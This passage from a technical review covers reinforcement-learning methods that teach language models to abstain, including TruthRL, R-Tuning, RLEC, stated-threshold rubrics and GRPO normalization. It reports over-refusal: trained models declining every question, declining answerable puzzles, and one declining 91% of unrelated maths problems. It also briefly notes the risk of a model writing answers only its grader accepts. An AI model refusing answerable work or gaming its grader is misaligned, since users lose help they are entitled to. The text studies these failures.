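Qwen's results roughly match what the formula recommends. From the first row to the last, its share of right answers fell by 12.6 points and its share of wrong answers fell by 29. About 30% of the answers it gave up would therefore have been right, well below the threshold of 0.65. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

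*Abstain-R1* (2026) approached the same trade-off by penalizing abstentions on answerable questions. Without this penalty, the model declined many more of these questions and its accuracy on them dropped sharply. A penalty of 1 led to fewer needless refusals than a penalty of 0.5, as expected, since a larger penalty for abstaining lowers the confidence threshold for answering.

### Where trained models depart from the formula

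Granite's complete refusal in the last row is harder to explain. With a = 0, Granite answered 21% of the questions and got about 71% of those right. Under the higher abstention reward, those answers would have earned an average of 0.43 each, more than the 0.3 for abstaining. The Qwen3-1.7B model that Mohamadi and colleagues trained on MedMCQA at almost the same threshold still answered 21% of the questions.

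The state of the model before reinforcement learning can matter more than the reward. Jha and colleagues also trained Granite after first fine-tuning it to say "I don't know" to the MedMCQA questions it had got wrong. With a = 0, the fine-tuned version declined to answer 7% of the questions, compared with 78% without fine-tuning. The fine-tuned version's abstention rate stayed between 4% and 8% as the threshold rose from 0.25 to 0.55.

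On Hendrycks Math (also called MATH), Granite had the opposite problem. Before training, it said "I don't know" in only 0.03% of its responses, which gave GRPO almost nothing to reinforce. After training at a threshold of 0.375, it never abstained. When it was first fine-tuned to decline the problems it got wrong, it abstained too often, declining 44% of the problems even at a threshold of 0.25. Compared with the original model, its share of right answers fell by 28 percentage points and its share of wrong answers fell by 17, so it must have declined many problems that it had a good chance of solving.

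Mohamadi and colleagues found a clearer failure with logic puzzles about an island where each inhabitant either always lies or always tells the truth. At λ = 1, Qwen3-1.7B learned to decline about 60% of the hard puzzles and 10% of the easy ones. At λ = 20, it declined everything and scored zero. The copy trained at λ = 10 scored 0.56 per puzzle when evaluated with a 20-point penalty for errors, so the model was capable of a much better policy than the one it learned at λ = 20. The λ = 10 copy had nearly failed in the same way, declining 97% of the easy puzzles around step 80 but only about 10% by step 300.

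Even after recovering, the λ = 10 model declined some puzzles it should have answered. It abstained about 70% of the time on two puzzles that the λ = 0 model solved in every attempt. It also abstained in every attempt at a puzzle that the λ = 0 model solved 87.5% of the time, but that follows the formula, because 87.5% is below the λ = 10 threshold of 0.91.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested whether the threshold applies to each question separately. They used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which was right in 70.1% of its attempts at a set of grade-school mathematics problems. For a problem with exactly that success rate, answering and abstaining pay equally when λ is 0.701/0.299, or about 2.34. They trained the model for 100 steps at two penalties below this value and two above it:

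| λ | t | Problems declined after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 0.37 | 1–3% |
| 1.88 | 0.65 | 3% |
| 2.93 | 0.75 | about 6% |
| 9.38 | 0.90 | 99% or more |

The model either answered nearly every problem or declined nearly every problem. If it had applied the threshold to each problem, abstention should have risen gradually as the penalty grew and more problems fell below the threshold. At the two lowest penalties, the model still answered most of the problems on which its original success rate was below the threshold. At the highest penalty, it declined even problems it had originally solved in all eight attempts.

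The result at λ = 2.93 suggests why. The model's average accuracy was at first too low for answering to earn more than abstaining, but it rose above 0.75 within 40 steps, and the model kept answering. What the model learned seems to have depended mainly on whether its average accuracy exceeded the threshold, rather than on its chance of solving each problem. The model was somewhat selective at this penalty, declining 11% of the problems it had originally solved in at most five of eight attempts and 1% of the others. The MATH models that Mohamadi and colleagues trained were more selective, so an all-or-nothing outcome is not inevitable.

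## Stating the penalty in the question

A model trained with a single error penalty applies the same confidence threshold to every question. On an ordinary test, which doesn't penalize errors, the cautious copy that Mohamadi and colleagues trained on MATH at λ = 10 would score far below the copy trained without a penalty. A model like the cautious one might be the better choice in a clinic, though. A developer could train a separate model for each use, but a general chatbot may get a quiz question in one conversation and a question about a drug dose in the next.

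Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question, which would let one model handle both. They call this an open rubric, while a closed rubric leaves the scoring out of the question. When examiners tell students how they will mark wrong answers, students adjust how often they guess. Language models usually aren't told the penalty, which graders apply only after the model has answered.

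An open rubric with a threshold of 75% can take two forms. The first gives the model the scoring, which is 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and minus 3 for a mistake, and instructs it to answer only if it is more than 75% confident. The second instructs the model to abstain if its chance of being right is below 75%, and specifies that abstaining earns 75% of the credit for a right answer. If errors carry no penalty, the rubric instructs the model to make its best guess.

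Both wordings give the threshold as well as the points, so the model does not have to calculate one from the other, which is easy to get wrong. The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues pairs the 75% threshold with a penalty of 2, but that penalty would set the threshold at 67%. The preprint also introduced the term "behavioral calibration" for correctly following whatever threshold is stated.

### The four-model experiment

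Kalai and colleagues wanted to know whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt methods that reduce hallucination. They tested one simple method on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The model answers a question twice, then judges whether its answers are consistent. If they are, it gives the first answer. Otherwise, it abstains.

Each model answered all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with and without this consistency check. The researchers used the plain questions first, and then added the abstention-credit wording for penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. They collected the answers to the plain questions only once and rescored them at each penalty, since a penalty that the model never sees cannot affect its answers (*Reproducing the experiments*, the guide to their code, explains this step). The table gives the average score per question for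 the two lowest penalties:

| Model | Consistency check | Closed rubric, λ = 0 | Closed rubric, λ = 1 | Open rubric, λ = 0 | Open rubric, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | No | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Yes | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | No | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | No | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
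| Grok 4 | Yes | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.17 |

Under a closed rubric with no penalty, the score is accuracy. The check lowered accuracy for every model, by between 3 percentage points (Claude) and 13 (Grok), so a developer who cared only about accuracy would not use it. But the share of questions answered wrongly (the first column of scores minus the second) also fell, from 44% to 14% for GPT-5 and from 47% to 15% for Grok. GPT-5 lost roughly one right answer for every four errors it avoided.

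Under open rubrics, the check improved every model's score at all four penalties. Kalai and colleagues conclude that open rubrics would consistently encourage developers to adopt it. However, a hidden penalty of 1 was enough to make the check worthwhile for all four models. The gain at λ = 0 also came from a different procedure. That rubric forbids abstaining, so the researchers asked the model to choose the better of its two answers instead of checking whether they agreed. The open rubric matters here because it states the penalty, which determines the procedure to use.

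In the λ = 1 rows without the check, stating the penalty alone raised Grok's score from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. Conversely, a rubric instructing Claude to guess raised its accuracy from 37% to 46%.

All four models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. Without the check, every model had a negative score at λ = 3 and at λ = 9, so each would have scored higher by declining all 4,326 questions. A negative score at λ = 3 means that fewer than 75% of the model's answers were right, even though its instructions in the rubric were to abstain when it was less than 75% confident.

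### Whether models respond to the number or the wording

Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 frontier models that they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer, and tested them on grade-school mathematics, medical questions and graduate-level science. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of the questions wrong, and the size of the penalty made little difference. These results may differ from those of the SimpleQA experiment partly because a model can reason its way to some answer in mathematics more easily than it can for an obscure fact.

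An open rubric states that a model may abstain and how confident it should be before it answers. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* separates the effects of these two instructions, using 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on an average of 20% of 500 trivia questions. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, the same increase reduced abstention by 5.5 points, although a higher threshold should lead to more abstention.

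In another test, the prompt stated the probability that the model's answer was right, so the model only had to compare that number with the threshold. The threshold still had almost no effect on its choice. Eight other open models of up to 32 billion parameters also changed their abstention rates by less than 5 points between thresholds of 50% and 90% when the prompt included the "I abstain" line. A high abstention rate under an open rubric can therefore be a reaction to the word "abstain" rather than to the penalty for a wrong answer.

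Some models respond to the threshold but are too cautious. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) estimates that a model with 80% confidence is equally likely to answer and to abstain when the threshold is about 46%. A model following the rule would keep answering until the threshold reached 80%.

### Training on stated thresholds

Training can, in principle, teach a model what the stated number means. For each training question, the developer draws a threshold at random, states it in the prompt, and penalizes errors by the matching amount. The model can then be rewarded for guessing on a question at one threshold and for abstaining on the same question at another.

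Wu, Liu and colleagues tried this with Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Instruct in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They used GRPO to train the model on competition mathematics, with thresholds drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. At every threshold t, they wanted the model's accuracy to be above t on the questions it answered, and the accuracy it would have had on the questions it declined to be below t.

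The model's error and abstention rates barely depended on the threshold. It also declined too many questions at a threshold of zero, where it should have answered everything, and often did worse than a copy trained with a binary reward. Wu and colleagues concluded that random thresholds made the training signal too noisy for the model to learn a consistent strategy.

They then trained the model to report its confidence instead, with a reward that averages over all thresholds, and used a separate rule to withhold answers whose confidence was below the user's threshold. On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems, they measured how much withholding answers improved the ratio of right to wrong answers across thresholds, compared with answering everything. On a logarithmic scale, the gain was 0.80, compared with 0.10 for the copy trained with a binary reward and 0.21 for GPT-5.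 The paper calls this successful method behaviorally calibrated, but the model is no longer given the threshold and no longer decides whether to abstain.

Mohamadi and colleagues had slightly more success with stated penalties. They trained a single model on MATH, drawing λ from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10. The model abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across models trained separately at each penalty. A model trained at a constant penalty of 3.6, the average of the five values, did slightly better overall. The single model seems to have mostly learned one compromise between the penalties.

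#### Keeping the threshold in the training signal

He and colleagues attribute the failure of Wu and colleagues' method to how GRPO calculates advantages. Suppose a group of eight responses contains six wrong answers and two abstentions. Each wrong answer scores −1 if λ = 1 and −9 if λ = 9. But once GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, the advantages are −0.58 for a wrong answer and +1.73 for an abstention with either penalty. The size of the penalty affects the advantages only in groups that include right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and He and colleagues found that such groups were rare.

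Their method, RLEC, leaves out the division. This creates another problem, because the penalty grows so steeply as the threshold approaches 1 that questions with high thresholds can dominate training. RLEC therefore multiplies all three rewards by

$$(1-t)^b$$

This factor shrinks the rewards at high thresholds without changing when the model should answer. The exponent b rises from 0 to 1 during training. When He and colleagues kept b at 0, the model learned early to distinguish thresholds, but its abstention rate fluctuated sharply. The model hardly learned to distinguish them when b stayed at 1.

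They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 30,000 questions, half from competition mathematics and half from HotpotQA, a set of factual questions. Across eight benchmarks, raising the stated threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the average abstention rate from about 19% to 49%. Accuracy on the answered questions rose from about 68% to 81%. When the prompt required an answer to every question, the model got 57.4% right, compared with 58.2% for a copy trained with a binary reward, so it had lost little of its ability to answer.

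This is much better control than earlier attempts achieved, although 81% is still below the stated 90%. Leaving out the division probably doesn't fully explain the improvement, since Mohamadi and colleagues also left it out and found only a weak response. Differences in the training questions and reward scaling may also matter.

The results were much worse for obscure facts. On SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA, the RLEC model's accuracy on the questions it answered fell short of the stated threshold by an average of 38 percentage points, compared with 39 for the copy trained with a binary reward. RLEC reduced errors because the model answered fewer questions, but its answers were hardly more reliable. With penalties matched to the thresholds, its average score was still below zero, the score it would have received for refusing every question.

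He and colleagues point out that errors on such questions often come from missing knowledge, which limits how much confidence control can help. The model got only about 5% of these questions right when it had to answer. Still, if it had distinguished those questions from the rest, its accuracy should have risen sharply as it abstained more.

### Thresholds absent from training

A model could learn what to do at the thresholds it was trained on without learning the general rule. RLEC's training used thresholds up to 0.90, in steps of 0.01, so He and colleagues tested it at 0.91 to 0.95 on two rounds of a US school mathematics competition. Abstention continued to rise, and accuracy generally met the stated threshold. This is encouraging, but the new thresholds were very close to those used in training.

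Terven and colleagues left larger gaps between training thresholds, training Qwen3-14B at 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90 and testing it at 0.65 and 0.85. As a control, they trained a version whose prompts stated the same thresholds but whose rewards were always based on 0.75. The comparisons between versions were inconclusive, perhaps because each training run used only 504 questions.

A separate model, trained to judge whether the original model's answers were right, worked better. On TriviaQA, the baseline was a filter based on the original model's own confidence, adjusted to match how often it was right. Compared with that filter, the separate model raised coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and reduced the error rate among answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. On Natural Questions, however, it still scored lower than refusing every question would have.

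*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* also reports a training experiment that used supervised examples rather than rewards. The examples taught OLMo 3 7B, an open model, to answer only when its estimated chance of being right was above the stated threshold. After training at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, the model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at an unseen threshold of 0.3, where it should have answered more. Training at four thresholds largely fixed this problem. The model then answered 64% of questions at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at an unseen 0.75. At unseen thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6, it scored better than it would have by refusing every question, but at 0.75 it did not. Training on more thresholds seems to help a model interpolate between them, although this version also had more training examples and the result comes from a single run.

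### Users who rarely state the stakes

Kalai and colleagues accept that closed rubrics are more realistic, because users rarely say how confident an answer needs to be. They suggest that tests with hidden penalties suited to each question could measure whether a model recognizes how much harm an error would do, though they note that such harm is difficult to assess. They also acknowledge that scoring only right answers, wrong answers and abstentions leaves out hedged replies such as "I would guess", which may be what a user wants.

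The objection is weaker when a product has one purpose. The 2025 preprint suggests that the threshold could go in the system message, the standing instructions a company gives a model before any user's question. A clinic could set a threshold of 90% there, and its patients would never need to mention it. A general chatbot would still have to infer the stakes from each question, and a model that follows a stated threshold may not be able to do that. None of the training experiments above tested whether a model can infer the stakes.

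Even a clinic would need the model to follow the threshold alongside its other instructions. The OLMo model trained at two thresholds answered 1% of questions when the stated threshold was 0.75. When the researcher also asked for a reply of a few words, it answered at least 93%. The version trained at four thresholds also went back to answering 93%.

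## Training with the basic ternary reward

A developer who always uses the same penalty does not need to state it in the question, because the model can learn from the rewards alone. The simplest choice is λ = 1, which gives rewards of 1, 0 and −1 and a threshold of 0.5. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this scheme at Meta in *TruthRL*, and several later papers use their method as a baseline.

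### How TruthRL trains a model

Wei, Yang and colleagues trained two open models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on questions from CRAG. Pan and colleagues, who reran the method, put the training set at only 656 questions. Every question has a reference answer, but the models can't answer many of the questions correctly, so training includes questions they should decline as well as ones they should answer.

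The prompt contains the question and the time it was asked, since some answers change. It instructs the model to reason step by step and give a final answer in a box. It also tells the model to write "I don't know" if it is uncertain or doesn't know, and "invalid question" if the question assumes something false. In the version with retrieval, the prompt also includes text from up to 50 web pages and a warning that the pages may not help. The prompt does not mention the penalty in either version.

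The prompts allow the model to say "I don't know", so GRPO has some abstentions to reinforce. Before training, with these prompts, Llama declined about 8% of CRAG questions with retrieval and 15% without it.

A language model then grades each final answer against the reference. It is instructed to treat the reference as correct, reject answers that contradict themselves, and accept a number only if it matches almost exactly. For example, when asked how many times the singer Lizzo has won the Grammy Award for Album of the Year, a model answered "0". The grader accepted this, although the reference was a sentence explaining that she has never won it but has two nominations.

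The remaining settings are typical for GRPO. Each update uses 64 questions, so one pass through the training set takes about ten updates. The KL coefficient β is 0.001, the value Guo and colleagues used for DeepSeek-R1. In their rerun, Pan and colleagues sampled eight responses per question and trained for 20 updates, which took under seven hours on 16 GPUs.

Wei, Yang and colleagues use a group of only two responses, an abstention and a wrong answer, to explain why the third reward value matters. Their binary reward is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, which has the same effect in standard GRPO as 1 and 0. The advantages are:

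| Response | Binary reward | Advantage | Ternary reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | −1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Wrong answer | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

When a group contains an abstention and a wrong answer, the model learns nothing from comparing them under the binary reward, but training with the ternary reward makes the abstention more probable and the wrong answer less probable. If the group instead contains an abstention and a right answer, both rewards discourage the abstention equally.

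### R-Tuning, the supervised alternative

Supervised fine-tuning can also teach a model to abstain, but someone must first decide which questions it should decline. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, decided by asking the model each training question once. They kept the correct answer in every training example and added "I am sure" if the model had been right or "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. The fine-tuned model gives an answer and then states whether it is sure. In a variant, they replaced the answer with an expression of uncertainty.

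The researchers tested R-Tuning on FalseQA, a set of questions that contradict common sense. LLaMA-7B, an early Meta model, refused to answer 97% of them after R-Tuning and 18% after ordinary fine-tuning. A model that refused every question would have scored higher. The researchers also used average precision to measure how well the models ranked right answers above wrong ones. On unfamiliar subjects in MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, LLaMA-13B scored 77.4 after R-Tuning and 67.4 after ordinary fine-tuning. But on unfamiliar topics in ParaRel, a test of factual knowledge, R-Tuning lowered LLaMA-7B's score from 78.1 to 74.6.

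Wei, Yang and colleagues compared TruthRL with a stricter version of R-Tuning. They sampled 256 responses to each training question and replaced the reference answer with "I don't know" only if all 256 were wrong. They then fine-tuned the model on the resulting answers.

This rule sets a very low bar for answering. A question that the model gets right in 1% of its attempts has about a 92% chance of at least one success in 256, so fine-tuning would usually teach the model to answer it, even though the ternary reward would favour abstaining because the model is wrong 99% of the time. Labels from a single attempt can be too strict. A question that the model gets right 80% of the time still has a one-in-five chance of being labelled "unsure".

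Relabelling can also prepare a model for reinforcement learning, as in Jha and colleagues' experiments on Granite. They also tried changing a random 30% of the training answers to "I don't know". This makes abstentions more common without linking them to the questions the model gets wrong.

### Results with and without retrieval

Llama gave these results on CRAG, as percentages of all questions. "Rejection fine-tuning" uses the same 256-sample labels as R-Tuning, but trains the model on its own reasoning, choosing responses that end in a right answer or, for the questions it always missed, in "I don't know":

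| Method | With retrieval: right | Wrong | Declined | Without: right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 | 40.1 | 44.5 | 15.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 50.7 | 49.3 | 0 | 28.9 | 71.1 | 0 |
| Rejection fine-tuning | 45.1 | 48.8 | 6.1 | 40.4 | 48.1 | 11.5 |
| R-Tuning | 48.4 | 33.1 | 18.5 | 25.8 | 39.5 | 34.7 |
| GRPO, binary reward | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 | 42.8 | 57.2 | 0 |
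| TruthRL | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 | 38.7 | 16.3 | 45.0 |

With retrieval, TruthRL's ternary reward cut the hallucination rate from 43.5% to 19.4% and raised accuracy from 48.8% to 56.6%, so the model had learned to answer better as well as to abstain. The binary reward raised accuracy more, to 60.3%, but the model almost never abstained and got 39.5% of the questions wrong. Per hundred questions, the ternary reward produced 3.7 fewer right answers than the binary reward and 20.1 fewer wrong ones.

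Without retrieval, accuracy fell slightly for Llama and from 30.6% to 24.9% for Qwen. Qwen's hallucination rate fell much more, from 48.1% to 8.7%, so it avoided about seven errors for each right answer it lost. One likely reason accuracy did not rise without retrieval is that training on 656 questions can't add much to what a model remembers, though it can teach the model to make better use of documents.

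R-Tuning had a much worse tradeoff for Llama without retrieval, losing 14.3 right answers per hundred questions while avoiding only 5 wrong ones. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning also lowered accuracy sharply, so the abstention labels may not be the main cause. Both methods train the model on reference answers without any reasoning.

Results on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, support this explanation. Llama originally solved 83.0% of the problems, but only 16.3% after supervised fine-tuning on CRAG. After R-Tuning, it solved 2.4% and declined to answer 91.3%. Rejection fine-tuning, which keeps the reasoning, left accuracy at 79.5%. The TruthRL model solved 84.6% and declined only 2.7%, so learning to abstain on CRAG did not make it refuse unrelated questions. R-Tuning also seems to depend heavily on the starting model. When Pan and colleagues reran it, it did well on some tests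 with Qwen3-8B but was the weakest method with Llama.

The comparison with the binary reward is cleaner, because both versions use GRPO and differ only in the reward for abstaining. Wei, Yang and colleagues summarize each result with a "truthfulness" score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. This is the average score per hundred questions at λ = 1, so a model that refuses every question gets zero. They also tested the CRAG-trained models on Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts. Across all four benchmarks, Llama with retrieval averaged 25.6 when trained with the ternary reward and 4.5 when trained with the binary reward.

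MuSiQue was the hardest dataset for the trained models. With retrieval, the Llama version of TruthRL got 15.0% right and 15.9% wrong, which is slightly worse than refusing every question. Without retrieval, it got 8.2% right and 16.0% wrong. Training had raised its score without retrieval from −54.2 to −7.8, but the model was still overconfident on these questions. Only about a third of the answers it gave were right, well below the 50% threshold that its reward implied. A replication in *KARL* also had less favourable results. After training on Natural Questions, Llama's accuracy on that dataset fell from 38.7% to 34.9%, and it declined to answer more than half the questions.

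### Variations on the reward and the training method

The experiments on the reward all used Llama with retrieval. In one, Wei, Yang and colleagues changed the reward for abstaining and left the other two values at 1 and −1. The results on CRAG were:

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 |
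| 0 | 0.50 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 |

They conclude that a reward of zero gives the best balance. However, the truthfulness score also counts an abstention as zero, which favours a model trained with that value. If an abstention earned half a point in the evaluation, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 would score highest, with 51.6 against 49.2. The answers the model gave up fit the threshold formula. When the reward rose from 0 to 0.5, the model gave up 6.1 right answers per hundred questions and avoided 3.6 wrong ones. So about 63% of the answers it gave up would have been right, which is between the old threshold of 50% and the new one of 75%.

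#### Adding information about knowledge or reasoning

A "knowledge-enhanced" reward uses the 256 responses sampled before training. If all of them were wrong, the question is labeled unknown, and an abstention earns 1 while any answer, even a correct one, earns −1. Otherwise the usual ternary reward applies. This change lowered average truthfulness across the four benchmarks from 25.6 to 23.2. Wei, Yang and colleagues suggest that the labels go out of date as the model changes, so a model that learns to answer a question it used to miss is penalized for answering correctly. The same labels improved the binary reward, cutting average hallucination from 47.7% to 38.3%, but the plain ternary reward reached 18.8%.

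The researchers also tried rewarding good reasoning. A language model scored a response's reasoning 1 if it supplied precise information for answering the question and 0 if it was vague or irrelevant. Adding half of this score to the reward raised the share of responses with good reasoning from 56.6% to 59.1%, but lowered truthfulness on CRAG from 37.2 to 36.1. Two other ways of combining this score with the reward gave truthfulness scores of 37.0 and 35.6.

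A bonus for reasoning can also change the threshold, the probability of being right above which answering earns more reward than abstaining. Before training, Llama's reasoning scored 1 in 92% of its right answers, 12% of its wrong answers and none of its abstentions. At those rates, adding half a point for good reasoning would lower the threshold from 0.50 to about 0.39. The model should have guessed more, but its hallucination rate hardly changed (19.1%, compared with 19.4%).

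#### The choice of grader

The choice of grader had a much larger effect. When Wei, Yang and colleagues replaced the language-model grader with a simple rule-based one during training, Llama declined about 96% of the questions and got none right. They attribute this to the rules missing partly correct answers and subtler errors.

Rejecting right answers could produce the same result, because it raises the threshold. At λ = 1, a grader that rejects half of all right answers and accepts no wrong ones raises the threshold to 1. A grader that uses fixed rules could plausibly reject that many right answers on CRAG, where the reference answer may be a full sentence, as in the question about Lizzo.

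A model trained with a language model as grader may learn to write answers that only that grader would accept. To check for this, the researchers had three language models from different developers grade the final CRAG results. TruthRL's truthfulness scores were 37.2, 35.6 and 39.7, compared with 15.2, 14.9 and 18.0 for R-Tuning, so the improvement does not depend on one grader.

#### Fixed preferences and fresh responses

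GRPO is an online method, which learns from new responses as the model changes. Wei, Yang and colleagues compared it with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), an offline method that trains a model on a fixed set of better and worse responses. For questions the model had never answered correctly in 256 attempts, the better response was "I don't know" and the worse one was a wrong answer. For all other questions, they paired a right answer with a wrong one.

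Llama's average hallucination rate across the four benchmarks was 51.1% after DPO and 18.8% after TruthRL. Collecting new pairs and repeating DPO lowered the rate to 31.7% by the third round, but it rose to 42.8% in the fourth. Online training probably explains part of TruthRL's advantage, but the two methods also reward different behaviour. When the model gets a question right once in 256 attempts, the ternary reward usually favours abstaining, while DPO's pairs never do.

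#### Larger and smaller models

The ternary reward reduced errors in models of different sizes. On CRAG, the hallucination rate fell from 45.1% to 21.5% for Llama-3.2-3B, from 27.1% to 18.2% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 26.4% to 17.3% for Llama-3.3-70B. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy also fell slightly, from 58.5% to 57.9%, so its improvement came entirely from replacing errors with abstentions. On the same questions, GPT-5 gave more wrong answers (24.7%) and more correct ones (67.0%) than the trained Llama-3.3-70B, and its truthfulness was slightly higher, at 42.3 against 40.6.

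### The evidence about knowledge boundaries

Wei, Yang and colleagues conclude that TruthRL's extra abstentions come from "a genuine recognition of the knowledge boundary" rather than from excessive caution. Their main evidence comes from difficult CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly, even with retrieval. The TruthRL version of Llama declined 84.5% of these and got the other 15.5% wrong. The versions trained with supervised fine-tuning or the binary reward got nearly all of the questions wrong.

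The contrast with those two versions is unsurprising, because they hardly ever abstain. Comparing the TruthRL model's behaviour on easy and hard questions is more informative, but its 24.0% abstention rate across all of CRAG is not a fair baseline, because the difficult set excludes the questions it answered correctly, which automatically raises the rate. The model also got 19.4% of all CRAG questions wrong, so it declined about 55% of those it did not answer correctly, still far below the 84.5% it declined on the difficult set. The model was therefore more likely to abstain when a question was hard for every method, which blanket refusal or random abstention could not explain.

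This analysis covers only questions the model should decline, so it doesn't show how many answerable questions the model also declined. The results on GSM8K help rule out general over-caution, but those problems test reasoning more than memory.

Some of the improvement comes from more correct answers rather than more abstentions. The researchers also tested CRAG questions that ask for a comparison, such as which of two named things is larger, because naming both candidates encourages guessing. TruthRL cut Llama's errors on these questions from 39.8% to 16.5%. Most of that gain came from correct answers, which rose from 49.5% to 68.9%, while abstentions rose only from 10.7% to 14.6%. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern when it compared TruthRL with a strong filter that withholds the original model's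 least confident answers. At equal coverage, TruthRL made fewer errors because it answered more accurately, not because it was better at choosing when to abstain.

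## How GRPO's normalization changes the penalty

TruthRL's main results use an error penalty of 1. A developer who wants a more cautious model would raise the penalty, but GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation can cancel the increase.

### Groups with two outcomes

Suppose a model declines a question in seven of eight responses and answers wrongly in the eighth. The rewards are seven zeros and one −λ, so the mean is −λ/8. The wrong answer is 7λ/8 below the mean, and each abstention is λ/8 above it. The standard deviation is

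$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{(7\lambda/8)^2+7(\lambda/8)^2}{8}}=\frac{\sqrt7}{8}\,\lambda$$

Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives the wrong answer an advantage of −√7, or about −2.65, and each abstention an advantage of about 0.38. The penalty λ cancels out, so these advantages are the same for λ = 1 and λ = 9.

If the eighth response is right instead, its advantage is +√7. Training then encourages a lone right answer as strongly as it discourages a lone wrong one, even if the developer meant an error to count nine times as much as a right answer.

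He and colleagues show that the same thing happens in any group with only two reward values. If a share ρ of the responses earns the higher reward, the advantages are

$$A_{\text{high}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}},\qquad A_{\text{low}}=-\sqrt{\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}}$$

Neither formula contains the rewards, so the advantages depend on which outcome is better and how common it is, but not on how much better it is.

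### Groups with all three outcomes

The penalty does affect the advantages in a group that contains right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. With three right answers, two abstentions and three wrong answers, the advantages are:

| λ | Right | Abstain | Wrong | Right, no division | Abstain, no division | Wrong, no division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.15 | 0 | −1.15 | +1.00 | 0 | −1.00 |
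| 3 | +0.98 | +0.42 | −1.26 | +1.75 | +0.75 | −2.25 |
| 9 | +0.86 | +0.64 | −1.29 | +4.00 | +3.00 | −6.00 |

When GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, raising λ from 1 to 9 barely changes the advantage of a wrong answer. It mainly brings the advantage of abstaining close to that of a correct answer, and both advantages approach 0.77 as λ grows without limit.

Within this group, the penalty still has its intended relative size. At λ = 3, the gap between an abstention and a wrong answer is 1.68, three times the 0.56 gap between a right answer and an abstention. The distortion arises when training combines different groups. Rewards differ by 1 in a group of right answers and abstentions, but by λ in a group of wrong answers and abstentions. The division puts both groups on the same scale, which makes the right answers count for more than the developer intended.

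An effective penalty can measure this distortion. It is the average gap in advantage between an abstention and a wrong answer, divided by the average gap between a right answer and an abstention. Both averages are taken over all such pairs within groups. For a given question, replacing λ with the effective penalty in the threshold formula gives the threshold that training actually applies. Without GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, the two gaps are always λ and 1, so the effective penalty equals λ, but with that division it depends on the mix of responses in the groups the model produces.

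Groups with three outcomes were already rare in He and colleagues' training runs and became rarer as training went on, while groups with a single outcome eventually dominated. Putting the division back into RLEC, the researchers' method for following stated thresholds, was enough to remove the model's response to the threshold. Abstention rates at thresholds of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 were then nearly identical throughout training.

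Dividing by the standard deviation of a group's rewards does not always cancel the effect of the developer's chosen rewards. TruthRL used standard GRPO, and its Llama model still abstained more when the reward for abstaining was higher. That model started out answering most questions, with right and wrong answers about equally common, so its groups were more likely to contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions together.

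### When the model rarely answers

The distortion is greatest when a model declines almost everything. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, analyse this case. Suppose a model answers a question with probability h, well below 1/G, where G is the group size. Most groups then contain only abstentions and teach the model nothing. Nearly all the others contain a single answer, whose advantage is √(G−1) if it is right and −√(G−1) if it is wrong. If answers are right with probability p, the average push towards answering is

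$$h\,(2p-1)\sqrt{G-1}$$

This is positive whenever p is above 1/2. The effective penalty is 1, whatever positive penalty the developer chose.

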